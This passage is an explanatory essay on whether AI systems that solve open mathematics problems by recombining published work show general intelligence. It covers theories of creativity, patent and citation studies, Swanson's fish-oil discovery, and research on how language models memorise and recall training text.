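# Does recombining published work count as general intelligence? Retrieval, synthesis and novelty in AI problem-solving

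## The question and the background it needs

Large language models are the artificial intelligence (AI) systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Companies train them on much of what people have published. By 2026 the models were solving research problems that specialists had left open for decades, especially in mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of the problems as fully solved.

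Some of the interest in these results comes from outside mathematics. Several AI companies aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can handle, or learn to handle, as wide a range of tasks as a person can. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Jeremy Avigad, who directs an institute for computer-aided mathematics at Carnegie Mellon University, said companies are interested because people have come to see combining the insights of machine learning with the precision of mathematics as "the key to general intelligence." If that view is right, a machine's ability to prove hard theorems is at least some evidence that it can think about other things.

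The usual objection starts from where the proofs come from. Howlett, in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, wrote of an earlier batch of ten results, in August 2026, that the model's trick was "superhuman patience for assembling puzzle pieces" and not a profound intellectual leap. Spelled out, the objection is that the machine took its ideas from other people's papers and stuck them together, that sticking ideas together is not thinking, and that the results therefore tell us nothing about general intelligence. That is three claims:

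- The assembly claim: AI solutions consist of pieces that other people had already published.
- The insight claim: putting published pieces together is not reasoning and takes no insight.
- The generality claim: success at putting pieces together does not show general intelligence.

Each claim can be true or false regardless of the others. The assembly claim is historical, and testing it requires the difficult task of comparing a solution with everything published before it. In *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, Mossel (2026) describes two accounts of language models. In one, they synthesise new knowledge from what people have written, and in the other, they retrieve other people's work and reproduce it without credit. The same lemma produced by a model can support either account, depending on whether anyone can point to a near-duplicate in the training data, which the major commercial developers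 do not make public.

The insight claim applies to anyone who assembles existing work, including people. Gowers (2026), in *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro*, grants that clever-looking AI arguments often turn out to have precedents, but adds that a good deal of perfectly good human mathematics also combines existing knowledge and proof techniques. A reader who accepts both remarks must either reject the insight claim, while still holding the assembly claim, or deny insight to many mathematicians.

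The generality claim does not depend on the other two. Frank (2026), in *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?*, points out that people gave the systems both the problems and the history of earlier work on them. His main doubt, though, is that mathematics, like chess, is a domain of formal rules, while the rest of science depends on experiments and on contact with a messy physical world. That doubt would stand even if every AI proof were wholly original. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, says OpenAI disclosed so little about its procedure that the system behind the October release could be a real step towards AGI or could have "no generality whatsoever". A system could also be general without anything one would call insight. If it only assembled existing work, but did so successfully in law, medicine and engineering, it would be general on a definition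 that counts only the range of tasks.

Howlett's article also includes an accusation that OpenAI's paper used arguments from recent work without proper credit. That is a separate matter, because a mathematician can understand an argument perfectly well and still leave out the citation.

### Language models, reasoning models and agents

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). To produce text, the program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats. The model's weights are numbers that determine how it computes these probabilities from the input. A large model has many billions of them.

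The weights start out random. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, developers run the model over an enormous body of text, the training data, which includes web pages, books, computer code and scientific papers. At each position, the training program computes a penalty, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives one of about 4.6. The program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller, and it does this over trillions of tokens. Weights that capture something of how proofs go help the model predict the next line of a proof, which is how training aimed only at prediction can produce mathematical skill.

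After training, only the weights remain. The model does not store the papers as files, although it can reproduce some passages word for word. It produces "tokens, not citations", in Mossel's phrase, and has no index linking a sentence in its output to the documents that shaped it.

A later stage, reinforcement learning, does not rely on imitation in the same way. Developers set the model problems, score its attempts, and adjust the weights to make the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. Aschieri's *What Is Creativity?* describes this as a chain from an objective to a gradient (the direction in which to shift the weights) to updated weights. It adds that in newer versions a language model judges the steps of its own reasoning. An attempt that scores well need not resemble any document in the training data.

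This kind of training produces reasoning models, which are language models that write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer. A model does only a limited amount of computation for each token, so it can do little work on a hard problem if it must answer at once. Writing out steps gives it more computation and lets it use each step as input for the next, so it can set up a case, run into a contradiction and try something else. When Gowers gave ChatGPT 5.5 Pro an open question about sets of whole numbers, it ran for 17 minutes and 5 seconds before it returned a construction.

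An agent is a model that uses tools in a loop. When the model outputs a search query, the surrounding program runs the search and adds the results to the model's input, and the model continues. François Charton, an engineer at the start-up AxiomMath, says in Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) that language models "have proven their worth at literature search", meaning finding similar problems or proofs in past work. Developers can also run many copies at once; Aschieri mentions a graph theory problem on which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra used 64.

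Published work can enter a solution through the model's weights or through a search. Both are retrieval, but only a search can leave a log that someone could inspect later. It also matters which system is being judged. In *The Mimicry Trap*, Gilestro's strongest claims about machine intelligence are mostly about models with tools, memory and feedback, and very few are about the bare pre-trained model.

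### What Lean checks

Many of the recent proofs come with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The idea is about a century old. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) gives David Hilbert's definition of a proof as a sequence of formal statements A₁, …, Aₙ in which each Aᵢ is either an axiom or follows from two earlier statements, Aⱼ and "Aⱼ implies Aᵢ". For example, if the sequence already contains "*n* is divisible by 4" and "if *n* is divisible by 4, then *n* is even", the next statement may be "*n* is even". Lean's rules are richer, but the principle is the same, and a computer can apply it without understanding the subject.

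Proofs in ordinary language, however, need a human expert to read them, and the expert can miss a gap. In Science Friday's *Could AI Make Mathematicians Obsolete?*, the mathematician Emily Riehl relays an argument that if an AI proof in ordinary language is beyond human understanding, mathematicians should throw it away and ask for a formalised one. A formalised proof was not always available, because only a limited range of mathematics could yet be written in Lean, as Castelvecchi (2026) reported in May in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* By October, according to Leech and colleagues, 42% of OpenAI's results came with a complete Lean certificate.

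A certificate's one well-known weak point is that a person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the original problem meant. Lean checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement. Small conventions can break the match. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 within the natural numbers gives 0, so a formula copied straight from a paper may become a different and easier one without anyone noticing. Four days after the October release, Leech and colleagues wrote that no one had yet confirmed the match for the results as a whole. They worried less about a theorem on the Riemann zeta function, a central object in the study of prime numbers, because its formal statement is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the function.

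Lean's check also gives no evidence for or against the assembly claim, because a proof copied line by line from a 1950 paper passes as easily as a new one.

### Four grades of novelty

"New" can mean several things, and a small example helps distinguish them. In this hypothetical example, only the chessboard argument and the theorem about jobs, both described below, have been published, although mathematicians today know all the answers.

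A tiler wants to know whether 2 × 1 tiles can cover an 8 × 8 floor with two diagonally opposite corner squares missing. A published proof shows that they cannot. If the floor is coloured like a chessboard, the missing corners share a colour, so 32 squares of one colour remain and 30 of the other, but every tile covers one of each. A system that gives this answer because the puzzle was in its training data is recalling a known solution.

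Next the tiler has tiles three squares long, and only one corner is missing. Two colours no longer settle whether the tiles can cover the floor. But if the tiler colours the diagonals with three colours in turn, starting from the missing corner, each tile again covers one square of every colour. The 21 tiles would need 21 squares of each colour, and the floor has 20, 22 and 21, so they can't cover it. Changing one part of an old argument so that it works on a new problem is called adaptation.

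The tiler returns to tiles of two squares and wants a rule for floors of any shape. Counting colours is not enough, because a floor can have as many black squares as white and still be impossible to tile, for instance if two black squares share a single white neighbour and have no other. According to a theorem about hiring, every worker can have a suitable job of their own unless some group of workers has fewer suitable jobs between them than members. If black squares are treated as workers and the white squares next to them as jobs, the theorem and the colour count together determine whether any given floor can be tiled. Combining these two published results, which nobody had joined before, is an example of recombination.

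Finally the tiler asks about tiles of any shape. Someone suggests walking round the edge of the floor, writing down a letter for each step, and calculating with the strings of letters under the rule that a walk round a single tile counts as nothing. If the tiles can cover a floor that has no holes, the walk round its edge must also count as nothing. Other people then use the method on floors where no colouring helps. The method is a new concept because it is not a known object applied elsewhere and others can build on it.

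In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) distinguishes searching through off-the-shelf examples from building an example out of basic ones by standard methods. This is close to the distinction between recall and recombination.

The borders are not sharp, as the tiler's last answer shows. Its strings of letters and its rule for cancelling them come from group theory, an older branch of algebra, so a strict judge could call the edge-walk a recombination. The same problem arises on a larger scale with real concepts. Aschieri traces linear algebra from the arrays of coefficients that Leibniz and Cramer used, through the nineteenth-century decision to treat a matrix as a single object, to Peano's definition of a vector space in 1888. The result is plainly a new concept, but it is hard to say which step made it new. According to Physics World, a good framework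 shows its worth when it keeps turning up in other branches of mathematics and other people adopt it, so judging one may take years.

Adapting a known argument can also involve a deeper step that the finished proof doesn't show. In the problem that took ChatGPT 17 minutes, the mathematician Mel Nathanson had in effect built his sets from powers of 2, and the model instead used a more economical kind of set that had long been known. Gowers thinks this swap of one standard part for another becomes obvious only after one has redescribed Nathanson's argument, and he finds it very hard to say whether the model did that.

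Recall is also hard to distinguish from reasoning, since a system can independently work out an answer that is already in print, and its output may look the same either way. Even a new fact may not be what people mean by novelty. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Dumbo Could Already Fly* calls "new information" notoriously hard to define and notes that, on a strict definition, AI had already supplied some in the form of protein structures.

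### The main positions

Some critics hold that models only imitate or retrieve, a view expressed in the phrases "stochastic parrot" and "approximate retrieval". Landymore's *Large Language Models Will Never Be Intelligent* quotes the writer Benjamin Riley, who allows that AI may "remix and recycle our knowledge in interesting ways" but thinks it can do no more. Others accept that models recombine, and even that this is a form of creativity, but deny that they create concepts. *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (Schneier on Security, 2026) argued this in August, but predicted that the limit would not last. A third view is that most human discovery has been recombination, which would make the assembly claim true but not much of an objection. Back of Mind's *it's in the literature* finds the machine version impressive, but doubts that recombination produced the era-defining breakthroughs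 or that it will transfer well to other sciences. For those who hold that only performance matters, intelligence is, in Gilestro's working definition, the capacity to achieve goals flexibly across a wide range of environments, especially novel ones. On this view, a critic who concedes the performance but denies the intelligence has to say what else is missing and what evidence would show it.

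## How human discoveries reuse earlier work

Scholars described invention as recombination long before language models existed. They did not agree on what makes one combination better than another, and the claim that putting published pieces together takes no insight depends on the answer.

### Combining, choosing and changing the rules

In his 1908 essay *L’Invention Mathématique*, the mathematician Henri Poincaré argued that mathematical creation consists in choosing which combinations of known entities to make, not merely in making new ones. Anyone could make new combinations, he wrote, but they would be infinite in number and most would be of no interest. A creator makes only the few useful ones: "Invention is discernment, choice." He thought much of this choosing is unconscious. In a passage that The Marginalian (2012) reprints, he compares the inventor to an examiner who sees only the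 candidates who have passed an earlier exam, because useless combinations hardly ever reach the conscious mind.

One of Poincaré's own discoveries shows what he meant. Bayesian Spectacles' *Henri Poincaré* quotes his recollection of a walk on a bluff, when he realised that the transformations of certain quadratic forms were identical to those of non-Euclidean geometry. A quadratic form is an expression such as x² + y² − z². Its value stays the same when x, y and z are replaced with certain sums of whole-number multiples of the three, and the same replacements move figures around a non-Euclidean plane without distorting them. Work on both subjects had already been published, and Poincaré's contribution was to notice that they shared these transformations.

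The economist Joseph Schumpeter applied the idea more widely. In *The Theory of Economic Development* he wrote that production combines materials and forces, so making something new means combining them differently. His "new combinations" include new goods, production methods, markets, sources of supply and ways of organising an industry, and a new method need not rest on a scientific discovery. But he counted only combinations that could not have developed from the old ones in small steps. He remarked that adding mail coaches, however many, never produces a railway. Mines had used both rails and steam engines before public railways existed, so a combination can break with the past even if all its parts are old.

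In *The Act of Creation*, the writer Arthur Koestler looked for a single mental pattern behind originality in science, art and humour. He called the fixed rules of any skill its code, and the range of moves the rules permit its matrix. For a bishop alone on a chessboard, the code is "diagonals" and the matrix is every square it could reach. He thought that someone who thinks inside a single matrix can perform only familiar kinds of task, and that originality comes from "bisociation", which connects two matrices that nobody had connected before. His first example pairs man and machine. This pair produces a joke when a dignified schoolmaster sits on a rickety chair and crashes to the floor, and a research question when someone asks how much acceleration a body can stand. The theory gives no method for finding the right pair, so Poincaré's problem of choice remains.

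Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, sorted creative ideas by what happens to the rules. Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, distinguishes three kinds:

- Combinational creativity makes unfamiliar combinations of familiar ideas. Physicists who described the atom as a small solar system did this, and the comparison worked because the two had some structure in common.
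- Exploratory creativity finds new things within an accepted theory or style, which Boden calls a conceptual space. A chemist who identifies a new molecule of a known type is exploring, since the rules of chemistry allowed that molecule all along.
- Transformational creativity changes the rules. If organic molecules are basically strings of carbon atoms, benzene cannot be a ring. The chemist Kekulé proposed that it was one, and so opened up the whole of aromatic chemistry.

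In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, Boden compares exploring to turning off the motorway onto a small road that was already on the map, and the most radical transformations to re-routing the motorway. Boden concedes that the line between the two is not sharp. Any change of rule, however trivial, makes possible something that was not possible before, so somebody has to judge whether the change was superficial or fundamental. Geraint Wiggins, a researcher in computational creativity, objected that transformation is only exploration one level up, a search through possible sets of rules. Boden answers that transformation alters some of the initial rules, while exploration leaves them all unchanged. This preserves the distinction, but somebody still has to judge how large a change must be to count as fundamental.

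She also distinguishes ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. A twelve-year-old who has never read *Macbeth* and compares sleep to someone mending a ravelled sleeve has been imaginative, although Shakespeare made the comparison first.

Surprisingly, Boden ranked combination as the hardest of the three kinds of creativity for computers to model. She argued that a program can join stored ideas endlessly, but needs an enormous range of knowledge to tell which results are worth keeping. One of the best programs she cited was JAPE, which made punning riddles (a depressed train is a "low-comotive") from a network of more than 30,000 linked entries and a handful of joke templates. Language models have since learned far more associations, so her estimate of the difficulty is out of date. Her explanation, that the difficulty lies in choosing which combinations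 to keep, repeats Poincaré's point.

### Why the supply of ideas stops being the limit

In *Recombinant Growth* (1998), the economist Martin Weitzman modelled new ideas as crosses between old ones, much as an agricultural research station breeds plants by cross-pollinating existing varieties. Each of N ideas has N − 1 possible partners, and dividing by two avoids counting every pair twice, so there are N(N − 1)/2 pairs. A hundred ideas give 4,950 pairs and ten thousand give 49,995,000, so a hundredfold increase in ideas gives about ten thousand times as many pairs to choose from.

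New ideas made by combining earlier ones can then be combined in turn. Suppose one pair in a hundred yields a usable idea. A stock of 1,000 ideas has 499,500 pairs, so it produces about 5,000 new ideas and grows to about 6,000. The next round has more than 17 million untried pairs.

But someone has to work on each pair to find out whether it is any good. If that takes one researcher a week, a hundred researchers can test all the pairs from 100 ideas in about a year. Testing all the pairs from 10,000 ideas would take a million researchers about as long. Populations and research budgets grow much more slowly than the number of pairs, so eventually most pairs go untried. Weitzman concluded that the ultimate limit on growth lies less in generating new ideas than in processing them into usable form.

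Allowing combinations of more than two ideas makes the imbalance much worse. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) treats each combination as a random draw from a distribution where very high values are rare. In the simplest such distribution, the best of K draws has a value of roughly the natural logarithm of K. With pairs alone, that is about 8.5 for 100 ideas and 17.7 for 10,000, so a hundred times as many ideas only about doubles the best result. If a recipe can use any number of ingredients, however, N ingredients allow 2ᴺ recipes, whose logarithm is about 0.69 × N. The best recipe then improves in proportion to the number of ingredients, and steady percentage growth in ingredients gives steady percentage growth in the quality of the best recipe. But K includes only the recipes somebody has evaluated, and a hundred ingredients already allow about 10³⁰, far too many to try one by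 one, so a good solver, human or machine, has to rule out nearly all of them without trying them.

### What patents and citations record

Patents and research papers both record what their authors combined, and two large studies have counted the combinations. *Invention as a combinatorial process* (Youn, Strumsky and colleagues, 2015) used US patents from 1790 to 2010. The patent office labels each patent with codes for the technologies that make the invention new. There are about 161,000 codes in 474 classes. Code 505/160, for instance, covers superconductors working above 30 kelvin in measuring or testing devices. The first patent to carry codes A and B together adds a new combination, and a later patent with the same two codes reuses it.

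Of the patents, 77% carried at least two codes. The share with only one fell from nearly half in the nineteenth century to about 12% by the end of the period. Roughly 60% of patents introduced a new combination of codes and the rest reused an old one, a ratio that Youn and colleagues stress hardly changed in almost two hundred years. Until about 1870, codes accumulated as fast as patents, but after that new codes became scarce while patents and combinations kept multiplying. Youn and colleagues conclude that invention is driven almost entirely by combining existing technologies.

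Many of these combinations join closely related technologies. In an earlier version of the study, Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues (2014) called a combination narrow if all its codes came from the same class. About half of multi-code patents were narrow before 1930. The share fell to around 30% in the decades after the Second World War, then returned to about half. Even for the patent on recombinant DNA, which made genetic engineering practical, 20 of the 24 codes came from one class. An invention can therefore change a whole field even if it mostly combines technologies from a single class.

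The way patents are classified weakens this conclusion somewhat. A patent examiner describes each invention with existing codes and adds a new one only when those are inadequate. With 161,000 codes available, an examiner can describe almost anything as a combination of them, including an invention that rests on a new idea. The codes also cover only what the office considers relevant to an invention's novelty, not everything the inventor used. When the office adds a code, it also relabels older patents that fit, so the record reflects how examiners later divided up technologies. The 60% figure is therefore good evidence that inventors keep finding new combinations, but weaker evidence that they do nothing else.

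Uzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, examined 17.9 million scientific papers. They paired up all the references in each paper's bibliography and counted how often each pair of journals occurred across all the papers from that year. Then they shuffled the citations at random, keeping the number of citations to and from each paper and their spread over time, and counted again. A pair's z-score is the difference between the real and shuffled counts, measured in standard deviations. In 1980 the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* paired with *Experientia* scored 21.55, which means papers cited the two together far more often than chance would predict. *Tetrahedron* with *Life Sciences* scored −17.67, which means papers cited them together far less often than chance would predict.

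Each paper then received two marks. Its median z-score showed how conventional its pairings were on the whole, and its tenth-percentile score showed whether it contained a group of unusual ones (a score below zero). A "hit" was a paper in the top 5% by citations over its first eight years. For papers published from 1990 to 2000, the hits per 100 papers were as follows:

| | With unusual pairings | Without unusual pairings |
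|---|---|---|
| More conventional half of papers | 9.11 | 5.82 |
| Less conventional half of papers | 5.33 | 2.05 |

The most cited work was mostly very conventional, with a few unusual pairings. Uzzi and colleagues found much the same pattern in other decades, across 243 fields, and when they defined hits as the top 1% or 10% of papers by citations. Teams of three or more authors included unusual pairings in 49.7% of their papers, compared with 36.1% for solo authors, but the teams' papers were no less conventional overall.

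These findings don't show that unusual pairings cause success, since a paper that draws on two fields also has two groups of readers who might cite it. A reference also doesn't show how an author used a source, which may have supplied the decisive idea or been cited as a courtesy. Authors also have reasons to look conventional. Newton, an example the study mentions, presented his laws of gravitation in accepted geometry, although the calculus he had developed was important in reaching them. The measure misses a new concept if the paper introducing it cites the usual journals. Einstein's 1905 paper on special relativity has no reference list, so it would have no pairs to score.

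### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

One case shows what combining earlier work can achieve. In Raynaud's syndrome, small arteries in the fingers clamp shut in the cold, and the fingers turn white and numb. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, proposed that fish oil might help. He had found two sets of medical articles that together made a case for it. He was not a doctor and had done no experiments.

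One set, of 25 articles, linked fish oil to certain changes in the blood and its circulation, such as lower blood viscosity. The other, of 34 articles, linked such changes to relief from Raynaud's syndrome. No citations connected the two sets, and no published paper had concluded that fish oil might help with Raynaud's. Swanson used the term "undiscovered public knowledge" for conclusions that follow from published work but that nobody has drawn.

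Soon afterwards, *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah, 1989) reported a trial in which 32 patients took either fish oil or olive oil without being told which. In the fish-oil group, the median time before an attack began in the cold rose from 31.3 to 46.5 minutes after six weeks. Among patients whose Raynaud's had no underlying disease, the researchers could no longer provoke an attack in five of the 11 who took fish oil, compared with one of the nine who took olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's came from another disease did not benefit. In a letter to an information science journal, Swanson wrote that the first report of the trial supported his main point, that separate but logically related literatures are potential sources of new knowledge.

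The trial does support the prediction about fish oil, although its groups of 11 and nine patients were small and the result in them was only borderline significant. The literature search could not replace the trial, because in medicine A affecting B and B affecting C does not guarantee that A affects C. The change in the blood might be too slight to matter, or fish oil might do something else that cancels it out. In mathematics, if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C, so a person or machine that correctly joins two published theorems has proved a third. This is one reason to expect recombination to go further in mathematics than in medicine, and to be careful about assuming that a success in one field will carry over to the other.

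Swanson's discovery is a very pure example of recombination, because he used "fish oil", "viscosity" and "Raynaud's syndrome" with exactly the same meanings as his sources.

### Advances that changed the concepts

Other advances did not leave the meanings alone, and people who doubt that discovery is mostly recombination tend to cite them.

Euclid's geometry assumes that through any point not on a line, there is exactly one parallel to that line. For centuries mathematicians tried to prove this from his other assumptions. In 1733 Girolamo Saccheri supposed that it was false, derived a long series of strange theorems and persuaded himself that he had reached a contradiction. About a century later, János Bolyai and Nikolai Lobachevsky started from a similar assumption, which allows many parallels through the point and makes the angles of a triangle add up to less than 180 degrees, but they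 accepted the results as a geometry in its own right. Many of the theorems were old by then, but Bolyai and Lobachevsky changed the idea of geometry, which no longer had to mean the one true description of space.

The equations for special relativity were also largely in print already. Hendrik Lorentz had published a rule for converting one observer's measurements into another's. It gives the second observer's time as t′ = (t − vx/c²)/√(1 − v²/c²), where v is the observers' relative speed and c is the speed of light. Because the formula includes the position x, two events at the same time t but at different positions have different values of t′. If two flashes one light-second apart are simultaneous for one observer, they are 0.75 seconds apart for another who is moving along the line between them at 60% of the speed of light. Lorentz treated t′ as a mathematical aid. Einstein took it to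 be the time that the second observer's clocks show, which meant that distant events could be called simultaneous only relative to a particular observer.

In the third case, the change produced a new kind of object. Older algebraic geometry studied shapes as sets of points that satisfy equations. The equations x = 0 and x² = 0 have the same single solution, so they define the same set of points. Around 1960, Alexander Grothendieck rebuilt the subject on schemes, which are spaces constructed from systems of algebraic quantities. The system for x² = 0 contains a nonzero quantity whose square is zero, and the scheme retains this quantity, so the two equations now describe different spaces. The whole numbers also have a corresponding space, with a point for every prime number, which let mathematicians apply geometric ideas directly to arithmetic.

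Psychologists who favour the combinatorial theory are not troubled by such cases. Simonton (2021), in *Scientific Creativity*, cites an analysis of 100 breakthrough discoveries and 100 historic inventions that found all 200 to be combinations, and he says special relativity combines representations too. This result may reflect the definition of "combination" more than the history, because it is hard to see what could have counted against it. If a combination may join representations of any kind, then every thought with parts is one, and so is every English sentence, since it combines letters of the alphabet.

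Simonton scores an idea's creativity as c = (1 − p)u(1 − v), where p is how readily the idea came to mind, u is how useful it proved, and v is how far the person knew beforehand that it would be useful. Each variable ranges from 0 to 1. An idea with p = 0.2, u = 0.8 and v = 0.5 scores 0.32. Applying a standard method that one knows will work scores close to zero, however well it works. Both may be combinations of earlier ideas, so calling something a combination doesn't show whether it is routine or inspired.

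The term "recombination" stays meaningful if it covers only results that specialists could have stated in their existing terms, without changing what those terms meant. Swanson's hypothesis and Poincaré's match between quadratic forms and geometry easily pass this test. Einstein's result fails, because "simultaneous for one observer and not for another" contradicts what physicists had meant by simultaneous. The difference between x = 0 and x² = 0 also fails if a shape is defined as a set of points. Non-Euclidean geometry is an intermediate case, because Saccheri could state many of the theorems but could not have said that there were two geometries.

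Any chemist of the time would have understood Kekulé's claim that benzene's carbon chain closes into a ring, and would merely have thought it wrong. By this test the ring is closer to recombination, although Boden treats it as the model case of transformation. In course notes, Thornton (2009) asks in what sense Boden's new concepts are "impossible" if somebody can construct them. Boden's answer has to be that they are impossible under the old rules, so whether a concept counts as impossible depends heavily on how one writes those rules down.

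A defender of the combinatorial theory can still reply that schemes are defined in terms of older algebra and topology. That is true, but every mathematical definition relies on earlier terms, since otherwise nobody could understand it. Beginning with Eugenio Beltrami in 1868, mathematicians even built models of non-Euclidean geometry within Euclidean geometry. Because every concept has old ingredients, a concept is new if people can use it to say and do things they could not before. Paty (1999), in *Scientific Creation According to Poincare and Einstein*, argues that Poincaré and Einstein both saw theoretical concepts as a "free choice" by thought, so Poincaré can be cited in support of conceptual invention as well as combination.

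The human record therefore supports the third main position, that most discovery recombines earlier work, but it doesn't show that all discovery does. Boden goes further and says that even historically creative artists and scientists spend the vast majority of their time on exploration, and that Crick and Watson mostly explored spaces that their rare transformations had opened. A standard that required a new concept every time would exclude most working scientists as well as AI systems.

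Conceptual change also supplies the material for later combinations. Poincaré's insight on the bluff connected two known subjects. Nobody could have made that connection in 1800, because one of the subjects did not yet exist.

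## What a model keeps from its training text and how it recalls it

A language model that completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin" could have reached the answer in several ways. The whole sentence may have been in its training text and been stored in its weights. The weights may instead hold two separate facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas, which the model combines when it answers. A model with a search tool may have looked it up. To tell which happened, researchers have to examine the weights, the training text or the search log. A model's proof may likewise come from a remembered proof, a remembered method or a paper found online.

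### Word-for-word memory

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, describe the standard test for memorised text. A researcher takes 100 consecutive tokens from the training data, gives the model the first 50 and checks whether it reproduces the other 50 exactly. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) uses a finer measure, the probability that the model gives to the whole continuation. This is the product of the individual token probabilities, so a slightly lower probability per token makes it much smaller. A model that gives each of 50 tokens a probability of 0.99 will produce the passage about 61% of the time, but at 0.9 per token it will do so only about once in 200 attempts.

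Exact matching misses near copies. In one case from *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), the exact continuation had a measured probability of zero, while continuations within five small edits of it had a combined probability of 0.863.

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B appears to have memorised most of several books and a few of them entirely. Ahmed and colleagues extracted long stretches of some books from commercial models of 2025, though most of their attempts yielded far less. Memorisation rates for training text in general are much lower and have been falling. Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) and *Gemini 2.5* (2025) both used the 50-token test, the second on more than 700,000 documents, and both report much less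 memorisation of long text than in earlier models. Developers can also suppress memorisation. *Apertus* (2025) describes two models that could not recite passages even when the passages appeared up to 128 times in training, because the developers had left selected tokens out of the training penalty.

All these tests push the model to recite. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, also measured how much models recite without being pushed, using three models whose training text is public. When they prompted a model with the start of a training document, the longest passage its output shared with the training text averaged 25 to 32 tokens. With ordinary sentences as prompts, the average was 13 to 18, and at most three outputs in 10,000 were complete copies of 50 tokens or more. With no prompt, the models often recited as much as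 they did when given the start of a training document, but most of it was licences, code and templates that occur many times on the web.

### How much the weights can hold

Producing a text does not prove that a model stored it. A model that correctly gives all 31 digits of 2¹⁰⁰ may remember them or may have done the multiplication. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, therefore define memorisation by compression. If a model gives a passage the probability *p*, a standard coding method can store the passage in about −log₂ *p* bits with the model's help. This is the training penalty again, with logarithms to base 2. The number of bits that the model has memorised about a passage is then

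M = log₂ (max(*p*, *q*) / *q*),

where *q* is the probability that a reference model gives to the same passage. The reference model, usually a larger one trained on far more text, accounts for what general knowledge of language makes predictable. If a passage takes 200 bits with the reference model and 150 with the model under study, the second model has memorised 50 bits about it.

Morris and colleagues measured total capacity by training small models on strings of random tokens, which contain no general patterns to learn. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from 2,048 possibilities, or 11 bits per token, so it contained 704 bits. As they added strings, the total that a model memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter (weight). Storing the weights at 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

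That constant depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per parameter from a similar experiment on a different family of small models, and Morris and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of about 2. But even at the highest of these figures, a model could hold only a small fraction of a modern training corpus. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model with 1.6 trillion parameters on 33 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits each, the parameters could hold 0.72 terabytes. At roughly four characters per token, the raw text comes to about 130 terabytes. Even compressed to two bits per token, it would need 8.25 terabytes, more than eleven times what the model could hold. The model's file size supports the same conclusion without the random-string experiments. DeepSeek keeps most of the weights at four bits each, so the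 whole file has room for little more than 0.8 terabytes.

The model therefore cannot contain all its training text word for word, but it could contain a chosen part. A million research papers of 20,000 tokens each, at two bits per token, would take up five gigabytes, less than 1% of the model's capacity. A model thus has room to memorize a large mathematical literature, but it probably doesn't, because models mainly recite text that was repeated in training. A model may well recite the proof that √2 is irrational, which appears in countless textbooks and web pages, but probably not a lemma from a single 1987 paper. It might still retain the lemma's content, because the statement may take only a hundred bits or so to store.

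Morris and colleagues then trained models on real text, and the models memorised individual passages until their capacity was full. With still more text, they memorised less about each passage and became better at predicting unseen text. One explanation is that a model without room to store every passage separately has to store what the passages have in common. With the largest training sets, from which the researchers had removed all duplicates, the models completed unseen passages word for word almost exactly as often as passages from training, so an exact completion showed only that the passage was predictable.

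### Tracing an answer back to documents

If a model has merged its sources, one way to find out which of them an answer depends on is to remove a document from the training data, train the model again and see whether the answer changes. Nobody can afford to do this for millions of documents. Influence functions estimate the result from the trained model alone:

I(*x*) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(*x*, θ)

- θ is the list of the model's weights after training.
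- L(*x*, θ) is the training penalty on the document *x*, and ∇L lists how much that penalty changes as each weight increases.
- f(θ) is the log-probability of the answer under study, and ∇f lists how much it changes as each weight increases. The raised ᵀ means that one multiplies the matching entries of two lists and adds up the results.
- H, the Hessian, records how the slopes of the average training penalty change as the weights move. Its inverse, H⁻¹, turns the pull of one document into the shift that the weights would make if the document counted for more.

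With a single weight, the formula is ordinary arithmetic. Suppose ∇L is −2, H is 4 and ∇f is 3. The negative ∇L means that increasing the weight makes the document easier to predict. The influence is −3 × ¼ × (−2) = 1.5, so giving the document more importance in training makes the answer more likely. For a model with 7 billion weights, H would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so researchers have to approximate it.

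In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) applied the method to two models from Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They ranked 5 million pre-training documents (2.5 billion tokens) by their influence on each model's answers to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. A typical factual question asked for the name and height of the tallest mountain in the world. The reasoning questions were school mathematics: two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, the slope of a line through two points, and linear equations.

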